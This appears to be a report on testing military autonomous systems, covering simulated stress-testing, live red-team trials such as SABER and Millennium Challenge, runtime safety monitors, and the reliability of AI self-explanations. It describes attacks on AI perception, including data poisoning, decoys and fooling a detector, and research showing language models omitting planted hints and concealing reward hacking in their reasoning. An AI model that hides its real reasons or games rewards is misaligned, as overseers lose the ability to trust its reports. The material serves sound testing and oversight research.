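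The program runs the same encounter thousands of times and builds a tree of the choices it has tried. At each branch it takes the choice with the highest value of

Q + c √( ln N / n )

where Q is the average reward that has followed this choice, N is the number of visits to the branch, n is the number of times the program has made this choice there, and c is a constant. The second term is large for choices with few trials, so one bad result does not rule a choice out.

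Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace an older system, TCAS. ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The agency supplied the software in compiled form, with its internal state hidden, so the researchers controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Because the same seeds always reproduce the same run, the search program could return to any earlier moment by replaying them. A government tester could do the same with a contractor's closed software.

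A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The program found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

These percentages are not collision risks, because the aircraft started on conflicting courses and the program had 2,000 attempts at each two-aircraft encounter. In 75 million ordinary simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision about 3.6 times in 10,000, about 17 per cent less often than TCAS. Where the program found nothing, the researchers could not tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed something.

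In one failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a simulated pilot took to react to a warning. By the time the pilot obeyed the instruction to climb, the other aircraft was above. The three-aircraft failures exposed a design fault. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and one that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others go around it. In some encounters, all three received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about this fault, which shows that the program had found a real problem without being directed to it.

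The researchers also ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the adversary for making one system fail while the other stayed safe. Starting from 2,700 encounters, the program found 28 paths on which ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS did not, and 39 on which the opposite happened. ACAS X warns pilots later to avoid needless alarms, and the delay occasionally leaves them too little time. After retraining the example drone's detector, an army could use the same method to search for scenarios in which the new version fails and the old one does not.

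The probability term is hard to estimate for an enemy's moves. Radar records show how often pilots turn or climb, but no records show how often an enemy will release a decoy 210 seconds into a chase. An enemy might also choose an unlikely moment because nobody expects it. Testers could keep the term for waves, wind and sensor noise, drop it for the enemy's moves, and limit those moves through the threat model instead. The program can also replay one encounter until its timing is perfect, which no enemy can do, so a decoy that works only if released in one particular second should worry an army less than one that works at any time in a two-minute window.

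### Searching for boundaries

To measure how wide such a window is, testers need to find its edges. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (2017) describes a program that Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues built to do this at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Their Range Adversarial Planning Tool looks for performance boundaries, places where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result. The tool is adversarial only in a loose sense, because all it does is move obstacles around.

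In the simulated mission, an undersea vehicle crosses a two-kilometre area to a waypoint and returns to a recovery point before its battery runs out. The positions of three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, can vary, so six numbers describe a scenario. The vehicle estimates the remaining distance as it goes and turns for home if it doesn't expect the battery to last. Its software was deliberately naive so that there would be boundaries to find.

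After some runs, the program fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the results. The model predicts the score of each untried scenario and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The program chooses its next scenario where the predicted score changes steeply and the uncertainty is high. If it ignored the uncertainty, it would keep sampling the first boundary it found. Afterwards it groups the runs by outcome and picks out neighbouring pairs with different outcomes. For the patrol boat, one pair would be the two runs with decoys at 90 degrees, one released at 240 seconds, which the boat passed by 20 metres, and the other at 210 seconds, which it failed by 70 metres. A test range can run only a few live trials, and testers learn more from a pair like that than from a trial with a predictable result.

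Mullins and colleagues tested the search on mathematical functions whose boundaries they already knew. It covered nearly the whole boundary in less than half the runs that an evenly spread sample needed. But adding a third input greatly increased the number of runs, and real missions have many more than three inputs. The laboratory later installed the tool at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport.

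The first version assumed that the same scenario always gives the same result. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) dropped that assumption in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*. They simulated ocean currents and a navigation system that drifts, and ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each. In three runs of one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely, then failed its mission but stayed safe, then completed its mission but broke a safety rule. Its sonar could not detect the no-go areas, so it had to rely on its estimated position to avoid them, and its planner did not allow for errors in that estimate. As the drift increased, the boundaries blurred until the program classed the entire test space as boundary. In a simplified model with enough noise, the adaptive search did no better than evenly spread samples.

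The remedy was to replace pass or fail with continuous measures, such as the distance from the waypoint. The boundaries these measures produced stayed in place even when the drift was so bad that the vehicle consistently missed its target. They were also more informative about how the vehicle makes decisions. In one pair of runs from the pass-or-fail version, the vehicle behaved the same way both times but touched a no-go area once, which reveals poor navigation. In a pair from the continuous version, it made different decisions about when to head for the recovery point.

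An enemy would do better to aim for the middle of a failure region than its boundary, because a decoy released a little early or late still works there. If the patrol boat fails only for releases between 209 and 212 seconds, the enemy will need luck, but a failure region running from 120 to 230 seconds would make the decoy a usable tactic. Testers therefore need to know the size of the region as well as the location of its edge.

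### Learned and language-model adversaries

The tree search in adaptive stress testing starts afresh with each encounter. A learned adversary carries over what it learned from earlier runs as a policy, a rule for choosing the next move from what it can observe. It can then react during a run, even in scenarios it has never met. The attackers that beat KataGo were learned adversaries. For the patrol boat, testers could restrict the policy's inputs to what an enemy crew would see, so that it would have to win without hindsight or access to the tracker's internal data.

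*Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge* (2021) describes an early version, in which a program learned by trial and error to choose scenario settings that made a cruise controller break its specification as badly as possible. The method includes prior knowledge because learning without it is slow. *Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer* (2026), a paper on software that manages drone traffic, describes two methods by Ding and colleagues that build scenarios in stages. In 2020 they trained an adversary to edit a scenario step by step, for example by adding another road user or changing an existing one. In 2024 they retrieved existing scenarios and combined features from them, which gave testers more control over the result.

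Large language models can also propose scenarios. *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (2024) takes this approach. These models are trained on a great deal of text about accidents and tactics, so the search need not start from random settings. The simulator still determines whether a proposed scenario causes a failure. Both retrieval and language models draw on recorded situations, which makes their scenarios more plausible but may also steer them towards attacks that a red team would have thought of anyway.

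Later work also builds on the Johns Hopkins approach. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) cites the 2017 article and likewise uses a surrogate, a quick approximation that predicts results so that the program can save its slow simulations for the most useful scenarios.

Much of this research began with civil traffic, where a collision is an obvious failure, nobody is trying to cause one, and data exist on how people drive. A military programme would have to define failure for itself and specify what the enemy can do. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that assumptions about adversary behaviour "may not fully represent real-world threats", and a better learning method does not correct them if they are wrong.

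### How a search can mislead

A program that has found one failure often finds it again. The 28 failures of ACAS X in the comparison with TCAS came from only ten starting encounters. Adaptive stress testing makes this worse, because after finding a failure it spends the rest of its search looking for a likelier version of it. Five hundred failures of the patrol boat might all involve the same buoy. Testers therefore cannot tell from the number of failures how many faults the system has or how often it will fail. Estimating a failure rate requires other methods, such as importance sampling, which corrects for the deliberate choice of bad cases. Lee and colleagues sorted their two-aircraft failures into groups by hand. *scenoRITA*, a test generator for driving software, removes duplicate tests automatically. Testers can also repair the first fault and search again.

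The patrol boat's score can miss a failure. If the decoy drifts alongside the motorboat, the patrol boat can follow the decoy for the whole ten minutes while staying within 800 metres of the motorboat. The program would record a comfortable margin and search elsewhere. More rules would help, but Mullins and colleagues warn that extra measures dilute the search even as they improve the chance of finding every boundary. Differences in units can also skew the search. Suppose a second rule requires the boat to report the motorboat within 60 seconds. The margin on that rule can never exceed 60, while the margin on distance can reach several hundred, so the smaller of the two will usually be the time. Unless the testers rescale the numbers, the program will mostly search for late reports.

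A program rewarded for finding failures will also exploit mistakes in the simulator. In some of the ACAS X failures, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. The simulator left out an earlier alert about nearby traffic that real pilots would have received, so Lee and colleagues judged these blunders even rarer than their model predicted. In another failure, they could not tell whether a real flight could have reached the starting positions. Noticing these problems took knowledge of aviation. Testers can replay a suspicious run, repeat it in a different simulator, and then try it at sea, since behaviour in simulation and in reality may differ. Real failures that the simulator cannot produce are harder to catch. The simulated ACAS X sensors had no noise, so the search could not have found a failure caused by noise.

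Computing time depends mainly on the simulator. Lee and colleagues could compare search methods on a laptop because their simulated aircraft moved in one-second steps, with at most 50 steps per run. A simulator that generates camera images and models physics in detail is far slower. Mullins and colleagues note that a mission can last hours and that some autonomy software cannot run faster than real time. Their later study of noise took 400,000 runs. At ten minutes each, that many patrol boat runs would take one computer 7.6 years, or a thousand computers just under three days.

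*On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (2021) describes a way to save some of that time. A neural network selects scenarios that look challenging for simulation, and most scenarios in the resulting test suites were challenging. But a network trained on past failures may reject scenarios that would reveal a new kind of failure, so testers should also simulate a random sample of those it rejects.

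## How do red teams attack real vehicles and aircraft in trials?

A search in simulation gives testers a list of suspected weaknesses, some of which will turn out to be faults in the simulator. In a live trial, a red team tries to make the real machine fail on a test range, amid mud, glare and tired crews. Each run takes far longer than a simulated one and could injure someone, so the organisers have to limit what the red team may do. Those limits can affect the result more than anything the red team or the machine does.

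### A week on the range

Suppose an army has an uncrewed supply truck that drives itself along six kilometres of forest track to an infantry position. The developer claims the truck will average at least 12 kilometres an hour even if an enemy platoon with two days' warning tries to delay it. A red team of engineers and soldiers has a week to prove the claim wrong.

Before the first run, the two sides agree on written rules of engagement. These cover which parts of the truck and its surroundings the red team may interfere with, where people may stand, and who can stop a run. A control group, often called the white cell, enforces the rules. It also decides the outcome of events that can't be staged for real, such as a mine exploding under the truck.

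The organisers then choose how much the red team knows. White-box access gives the team the full design, including the model's weights, and grey-box access gives it part of the design. With black-box access, the team can only feed the system inputs and see what comes out. Hidden-box access doesn't allow even that, so the team has to work from what an outsider could find out. People who have read the design cannot forget it, so organisers who want to compare these levels should start with the least access or use separate teams.

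The truck first makes a few runs without interference to set a baseline, and it repeats two of these every day because conditions change. Suppose it averages 18 kilometres an hour on Monday. By Thursday rain has softened the track, and the truck averages 14 undisturbed and 11 under attack. The attack cut its speed by 21 per cent from Thursday's baseline, which is a fairer figure than the 39 per cent drop from Monday's because it excludes the effect of the rain.

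In scripted runs, the red team repeats the same attack at the same place several times so that analysts can separate its effect from chance. In free play, the team can try anything the rules allow and changes its plan after each run. Free play turns up attacks that the planners hadn't thought of, but a single success doesn't show how reliably an attack works. Planners can address this by having the team repeat attacks it discovers in free play as scripted runs.

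Between runs, the white cell resets the range by clearing the track, but the truck may store a map as it drives, so Tuesday's fake obstacles could still be on the map on Wednesday. Wiping the map lets analysts measure each attack separately, while keeping it shows the effect of several days of interference, which is closer to what an enemy would attempt. Either choice is defensible if the organisers make it beforehand and write it down.

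The red team logs every attempt, including failures, and records how much time and money it took and what the team expected to happen. The prediction matters because a truck that stops for an unrelated reason can look like a successful attack. In the debrief, analysts compare this log with data from the truck and the range's own instruments. If the cause of a stop is still unclear, they repeat the run without the attack. The red team then shows the developer exactly what it did, the engineers make changes, and the red team tries again in a later trial.

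### Marines against a detector

The best-known field result of this kind came from a game in Squad X, a programme run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to make infantry squads more aware of their surroundings. The programme included a system for detecting people who approached the squad. Scharre describes the game in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* identifies his source as Phil Root, a DARPA official.

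DARPA's engineers spent six days training the system with a team of Marines. Business Insider, citing the book, reports that eight Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling as they went, and another walked up behind branches from a fir tree. They reached the robot without setting it off, according to WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023), a university article about the book.

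Presumably the detector had learned what people look like when they walk, stand or crouch, and nobody had somersaulted during the six days of training. The Marines fooled it without calculations or access to its software, but they had watched the system work for most of a week, longer than most enemies would be able to.

The episode is weak evidence because it is an anecdote that an official told to an author, without a detection rate or a log of what the software registered. Some of the tricks would also be useless in war, since nobody can somersault 300 metres with a rifle and arrive fit to fight, and a human sentry would have heard the Marines giggling. Organisers can exclude such stunts by giving the red team a military task, such as arriving armed within fifteen minutes, which the Marine with the fir branches could probably have done.

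### SABER

DARPA is now trying to do this kind of work systematically. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (March 2025), sets out a 24-month programme to build a model red team for battlefield AI, together with its tools and procedures. The team is to attack existing ground vehicles and drones that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years.

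Because researchers had demonstrated most attacks on AI models only in controlled settings, with access that few enemies would have, DARPA treats the published success rates as an upper bound. It calls it an open question whether attacks would get near that bound in practice. A programme page, DARPA's *SABER*, adds that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. (The Marines' cardboard box doesn't really count, since DARPA means attacks that exploit how a model computes.)

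SABER groups its techniques into four classes.

| Class | What the red team interferes with | What makes it harder than in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Objects and surfaces around the system, for example with decoys or printed patterns | Distance, viewing angle, glare and weather keep changing |
| Adversarial AI | The model's inputs or training data, in ways calculated to cause errors | The team may know little about the model |
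| Cyber | Computers that hold the data, the model or the sensor feeds | The team has to get in by itself |
| Electronic warfare | Sensors and signals, by means of emissions | The system may have several kinds of sensor |

DARPA is most interested in combinations of these. In one example from the call, an intruder corrupts the data used for retraining, so that the model gets worse in one environment but still performs well on test ranges. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and too little on the data, sensors and links around it (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*).

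Under the rules of engagement, the red team gets no passwords, planted back doors or copy of the model before it attacks. It receives some general information, and DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) promises experiments at all four levels of access, from white-box to hidden-box. The red team may break into a computer to alter what the AI perceives, but it may not take over the steering directly, because that would be an ordinary cyber attack. A real enemy would be willing to take over the steering, so the results will cover only the part of the risk that comes from the AI.

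*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out a schedule of four months of preparation, two nine-month exercises and two months for writing up. Each exercise includes four week-long experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first exercise, an autonomous ground vehicle crosses rough terrain to a goal, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, the team tries to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The two systems differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors and movement, so Bastian expects methods that work on both to apply to new systems as well, although two systems are a small sample for that conclusion.

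In the first experiment of each exercise, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. DARPA then scores its progress with a single number:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, scaled between zero and one. The three weights θ add up to one. A higher R means a more effective red team. DARPA wants R to rise above the baseline by 10 per cent in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth.

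Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first attack slows the vehicle to 60 per cent of its normal speed at a T and C of 0.5 each. Then R is 1 / 0.55, or about 1.82, and the final target is about 2.55. The red team could reach that target by slowing the vehicle to 29 per cent of its normal speed at the same time and cost. Or it could leave the vehicle at 60 per cent and cut T and C to about 0.19 each, which would make the attack cheaper and faster but no more damaging. Both matter to an army, since an enemy will use a cheap attack more often, but they call for different responses. Anyone who reads a SABER result will need P, T and C separately. (Bastian's slides also describe 1/R as a proxy for security risk, which is confusing, because 1/R falls as the attacks improve.)

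The design also makes it hard to test Bastian's hypothesis that a red team with the new tools will assess systems more effectively than one without them. By the ninth month the team will have had eight months to learn about the vehicle, so it would have improved somewhat even with the old tools. A second team that kept the old tools throughout would show how much, but it would be expensive, and DARPA's plan doesn't include one.

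The red team can adapt between runs but has no back-and-forth with the blue team, which operates the system. DARPA says it will share feedback with the blue team, although SABER itself does not work on defences. Corrupted training data may carry over from one experiment to the next, because each exercise includes a working system for retraining the models. DARPA promises to test this route of attack but doesn't guarantee that the blue team will train on the data the red team plants.

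SABER covers discriminative models, which interpret sensor data, for example by recognising an obstacle or judging whether ground is passable. In the ground vehicle, their output feeds the planning and control software, so an attack on perception can change how the vehicle drives. The programme excludes generative AI. Bastian says this is because industry already runs red teams against language models but pays little attention to the older kinds of machine learning built into battlefield systems.

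DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but the contracts came later. BAE Systems received $3.9 million on 1 February 2026, and Military Aerospace's *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $4.7 million contract for Lockheed Martin later that month. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract for physical attack techniques and field tests. If the 24 months began in February, the ground vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. No results were public by early December 2026. The experiments require secret clearances, and DARPA reviews anything participants want to publish, so outsiders may never see the most useful findings.

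### Millennium Challenge 2002

Organisers can restrict a red team so heavily that they decide the outcome themselves. The standard example is Millennium Challenge, which US Joint Forces Command ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002 with both simulated and live forces. It involved about 13,500 service members, according to DVIDS, a Defense Department news service. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, describes it as the most ambitious and costly military simulation in American history at the time. The exercise was meant to assess a new way of fighting called rapid decisive operations. A US force called Blue, with equipment projected for 2007, faced an unnamed country called Red.

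Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red's forces. His account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), was secret until 2024. Blue had sent an ultimatum with a deadline, from which Van Riper inferred when Blue would attack, so he struck first from the air, from the sea and with missiles. A retired naval officer with thirty years in surface warfare judged the damage, and his list of losses included major warships and amphibious ships. The control group ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper writes that the group calculated its figures from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to carry on.

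An error in the simulation favoured Red by preventing some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. After the error was discovered, the naval officer recounted Blue's losses without any of the hits by air-launched missiles, and the total fell by one cruiser.

Van Riper also listed the restrictions on Red and judged how much each would affect any assessment of the new concept. These are four of them:

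| Restriction on Red | Organisers' reason | Effect, in Van Riper's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on Blue's forces while they deployed | Blue could not revise its plan in that period | Moderate |
| No major attacks begun between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | Too few staff for night play | Significant |
| No chemical weapons | Out of character for the commander he was playing | Significant |
| Exercise director controls Red's forces from 29 July | Simulated forces had to match the live events | Very significant |

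After 29 July, the staff told Red's air-defence units to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes, and planned to turn off any that survived. On 5 August they had Red script a surrender on two of four disputed islands because Blue could not assemble enough force to take all four. Blue also failed to find Red's commander in the simulation, so the staff scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

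General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended Millennium Challenge as an experiment, which organisers may adjust to see what happens, rather than a free-play exercise in which one team simply fights another (reported by Nextgov, 2002). General William Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, also appealed to the nature of war games. Their defence had some merit, because thousands of people, ships and aircraft were booked for three weeks, and many of them would have had nothing to do if the fleet had stayed sunk.

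That justifies refloating the ships, but not reducing the recorded losses. After a reset, the first result stands and a new run begins, as when the white cell clears the forest track after the truck has failed. The control group instead changed the result of the first battle and later dictated how Red would fight, so the remaining days are weak evidence of how Blue would do against an enemy who makes his own decisions. Van Riper was not neutral, and he calls his own ratings subjective, but his report reproduces the control staff's messages, which are hard to dismiss.

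A report on the supply truck could usefully copy his list, giving each restriction on the red team, the reason for it and its likely effect on the result. The official who decides whether to field the truck would then know, for example, that it had passed against a red team that stopped work at five o'clock.

### The X-62A and free play in the air

A trial can have fewer restrictions if something other than its rules keeps people safe. DARPA and the US Air Force had to solve this safety problem with the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that machine-learning software can fly. In September 2023, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, the software fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The pilot could adapt within seconds, whereas SABER's red team adapts mainly between runs.

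The crews started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with head-on passes, in which the aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at about 1,900 kilometres an hour. Pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the software off. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the pilots had not needed to do so during the dogfights, but did not say who had won. The flights are therefore evidence that the software could manoeuvre close to another aircraft within safety rules, but not of how often it would beat a good pilot. Engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 flights since December 2022, so the flights tested a series of different systems.

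Safety rules also limit which tactics a trial can test. In a DARPA contest in 2020, held entirely in simulation, a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil, partly by using head-on gun attacks. Normal training rules forbid pilots to practise these attacks in real aircraft, so a live trial under those rules cannot show whether they would work.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

The X-62A had pilots on board to take over, but the supply truck has nobody. Runtime assurance gives part of that job to a simple monitor with a backup controller. On the truck, the monitor might repeat these steps ten times a second:

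1. It reads the truck's position and speed from sensors that the autonomous controller does not use.
2. It takes the controller's next command and calculates where the truck would stop if it carried out that command and then braked.
3. If the truck would stop inside the permitted area, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, it blocks the command and the backup controller brakes.
5. It returns control once the truck has been safe for a set time, or when a safety officer agrees.

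The distance the truck needs in order to stop is

d = v t + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 10 metres a second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, d is 5 + 12.5, or 17.5 metres. With a margin of 5 metres, the monitor has to act 22.5 metres from the boundary. On wet grass the deceleration might be only 2, and the truck would then need 30 metres. A monitor set for dry ground would brake too late, so its assumptions need testing too.

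The US Air Force has used the same principle on F-16s since 2014. A computer compares a terrain map with the path the aircraft would need to fly to recover, and pulls the aircraft up at the last moment if the pilot hasn't.

With a monitor on the truck, the safety officer no longer has to predict how the controller will react to each attack. The monitor should stop the truck before it reaches the spectators, whatever the red team does to the cameras. The red team can then keep its plans secret and change them between runs. This works only if the attacks cannot also affect the monitor. If the monitor and the controller both relied on satellite navigation, a false signal would give both the wrong position. Organisers therefore normally forbid attacks on the monitor, at least when people are nearby. If the fielded truck will carry the same monitor, the red team should attack it in a separate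 trial, at low speed in an empty area.

An intervention also ends the behaviour being tested. Suppose the truck makes 40 runs under attack. It completes 28, fails 3, and the monitor stops the other 9. The controller might have corrected itself in some of those 9, so the failure rate without the monitor is somewhere between 3 in 40 and 12 in 40, or 7.5 to 30 per cent. An analyst who counts the 9 as successes will report the lowest possible rate, and one who leaves them out will report 3 in 31, or about 10 per cent, with no better justification.

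Average speed, SABER's measure for its ground vehicle, would be misleading in another way. Every intervention slows the truck, so a monitor that intervenes too readily could make a weak attack look strong. The red team might even find that triggering the monitor is the easiest way to stop the truck. That would be an important finding if soldiers will use the truck with the same monitor settings, but an artefact of the trial if the test range has set wider margins for its own safety.

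Testers can recover some of the information lost when the monitor intervenes. They can record the blocked command as well as the one the truck carried out, count interventions as a separate outcome, and continue the run in simulation from the moment of the intervention. They can also repeat a few of these runs with narrower margins in a place where the truck can only hit foam.

### What a range cannot reproduce

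Even a safe trial gives the red team few attempts. If each run of the truck takes half an hour and the reset takes an hour, a nine-hour day allows six runs and a week allows 42. Fourteen of those are baseline runs, which leaves the red team 28, enough to test five attacks five times each. Live runs should therefore go to attacks that looked promising in simulation and to ideas that the simulator cannot represent.

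The cost of such work is hard to estimate. The award notice for BAE Systems, in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), gives the fact that little or no historical data exists for estimating the effort as one reason for reimbursing the company's costs instead of setting a fixed price. That may be standard wording, since DARPA has blanket approval for such contracts in research, but the reason is plausible for a field this new.

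Wear adds to the cost and can distort the results. After a week of trials, a truck may have a bent sensor mount and a scratched lens, and testers could credit the red team with failures that this damage caused. This is another reason for daily baseline runs. If a programme owns only two or three prototypes, its manager also has a strong reason to forbid attacks that might wreck one, even though those could be the most important attacks to test.

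Jamming is harder to arrange than most attacks because radio signals spread beyond the test range. A jammer that blocks the truck's satellite navigation can also affect airliners, phones and ambulances. Ranges therefore need permission from the civil authorities, and they may have to jam at low power, in remote places or for short periods at night. Engineers can avoid the problem by testing the truck in a shielded chamber or feeding false signals into its receiver through a cable. But the truck cannot drive its route in a chamber, and a cable bypasses the antenna, which may determine how well the receiver withstands jamming. According to Bastian's slides, the Department of Defense has no testing ground where AI red teams can combine cyber, physical and digital attacks.

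Red teams seldom have the enemy's real equipment. Testers may have to disguise one of their own vehicles as an enemy one, using panels to imitate its outline and a heater to imitate its engine. If a detector misses the disguised vehicle, the cause could be a weakness in the detector or an unconvincing panel. An imitation can also be too easy to detect, for instance if every fake tank on the range has the same heater in the same place and the developer trained the detector on pictures from that range. Testers can measure the imitation with the same sensors as the system under test and compare the results with whatever measurements they have of the real vehicle.

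In Millennium Challenge, Red had to meet a higher standard of proof for its equipment than Blue did. Van Riper's staff had to document every capability they wanted, while Blue fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than it could have had by 2007. The control staff also wrongly assumed in their model that Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones as soon as Blue destroyed its main network. Van Riper sent his most sensitive messages by courier because he knew that Blue could intercept electronic ones, and the control staff dropped their assumption only after detailed briefings on how Red communicated.

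## How far can a system's own explanation be trusted?

When an autonomous supply truck stops on a forest track for no obvious reason, the easiest way to find out why is to check what it reported. The truck may have sent a status message, while a software agent might have given several paragraphs of reasons. Both are self-reports, and the process that produces a self-report is often separate from the process that produced the behaviour, so one can go wrong without the other.

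### Four kinds of self-report

Status messages and confidence scores are the most common kind. A status message usually comes from a line of conventional code that transmits the value of some internal variable. "Tracking vehicle 3" means only that the tracker still attaches the label 3 to something in the picture. A confidence score comes from the neural network. In a common design, the network's last layer gives each category a number z, and the software converts these numbers into shares that add up to one:

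p(lorry) = e^z(lorry) / [ sum of e^z over all categories ]

If the numbers are 4 for a lorry, 1 for a shipping container and 0 for background, p(lorry) is 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94. The example drone followed the wrong lorry for fourteen minutes at that confidence, but the score may have been right, because the object was a lorry and the score didn't measure whether it was the same lorry as before. The formula also divides all the probability among its categories, so a hay baler that looks slightly more like a lorry than like a container or a field can get a high score as a lorry.

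Testers can compare a detector's confidence scores with ground truth. In a well-calibrated detector, about nine in ten detections scored 0.9 are correct. Suppose position loggers confirm 180 of 200 such detections by day but only 110 of 200 at dusk. Soldiers can then trust a score of 0.9 by day but should read it as 0.55 at dusk. This correction holds only until conditions change or an enemy changes them. The ring attack, for example, made KataGo's estimates of its chances of winning badly wrong.

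Status information can also mix observations with inferences. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that keeps a picture of the battlefield up to date from one watch to the next. The system passes on observations and its own inferences without marking which is which, so the officer who takes over cannot judge how reliable the picture is.

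Heat maps, also called saliency maps, are the usual way to explain an image model's output. One simple method calculates how much the score for "lorry" would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colours the most influential pixels red. The map shows where the influential pixels are, but not how the network used them. A red patch over a fake tank on a test range could come from a detector that responds to the turret or from one that responds to the heater inside.

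Some saliency maps depend little on what a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions ought to change. Maps from plain gradients did, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed when the higher layers became random. They looked much like the output of a program that only traces edges. An edge-tracing map of a lorry looks convincing because people recognise lorries by their outlines.

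A language model can produce written reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it acts. It generates this text one word or part of a word at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can influence the action. But the model does most of its calculation in numbers that never appear in the text, and many of these calculations run in parallel. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) gives this parallel processing as one reason the text can diverge from the computation, and compares the divergence to the way people rationalise their own decisions.

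Explanations given after a decision are even less reliable. If an officer asks a software agent why it recommended a road, the agent generates new text from the record of the conversation and what it learned in training about how explanations usually sound. This text cannot have contributed to the recommendation, because the agent had already made it.

Many military controllers produce no words. The truck's planner outputs steering and braking commands, and the drone's planner outputs a flight path. Testers of these systems have status messages, scores and perhaps heat maps, and they need cognitive instrumentation to get anything more. A developer could add a language model to narrate the truck's decisions, but it would be a second program reading the truck's logs, and it might misread them.

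Written explanations matter more for software agents. Richard and colleagues note that the Pentagon launched a programme called Agent Network in June 2026, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The agents will probably give reasons for each option.

### Experiments with planted hints

Suppose an agent has to choose one of four roads for a supply convoy and recommends road A. Testers then add a note to its files that reads "the brigade commander favours road C", change nothing else, and run it again. This time the agent recommends road C and explains its choice in terms of gradients and bridges, without mentioning the note. The testers know that the note changed the recommendation, because it was the only difference between the runs. Someone who saw only the written reasoning would think the agent chose road C because of its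 gradients and bridges.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) biased prompts, for example by suggesting an answer or reordering the options in worked examples. Models shifted towards the biased answer, but their reasoning did not mention the bias. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning instead of the prompt by cutting it short, inserting mistakes, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler. If the answer stays the same after a serious mistake is inserted, the model probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. Models relied heavily on the written reasoning for some tasks and hardly at all for others, and on most tasks the larger models relied on it less.

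Those models wrote out their reasoning because a prompt told them to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to reason at length before answering, which has helped. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that three reasoning models described the cues that had influenced them much more reliably than older models did.

Even the more reliable explanations often left out what had influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions and examined only the cases in which the hint changed the answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length did not indicate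 completeness. The researchers also trained models in settings with a reward hack, a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. The models learned to use the hack, but it appeared in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

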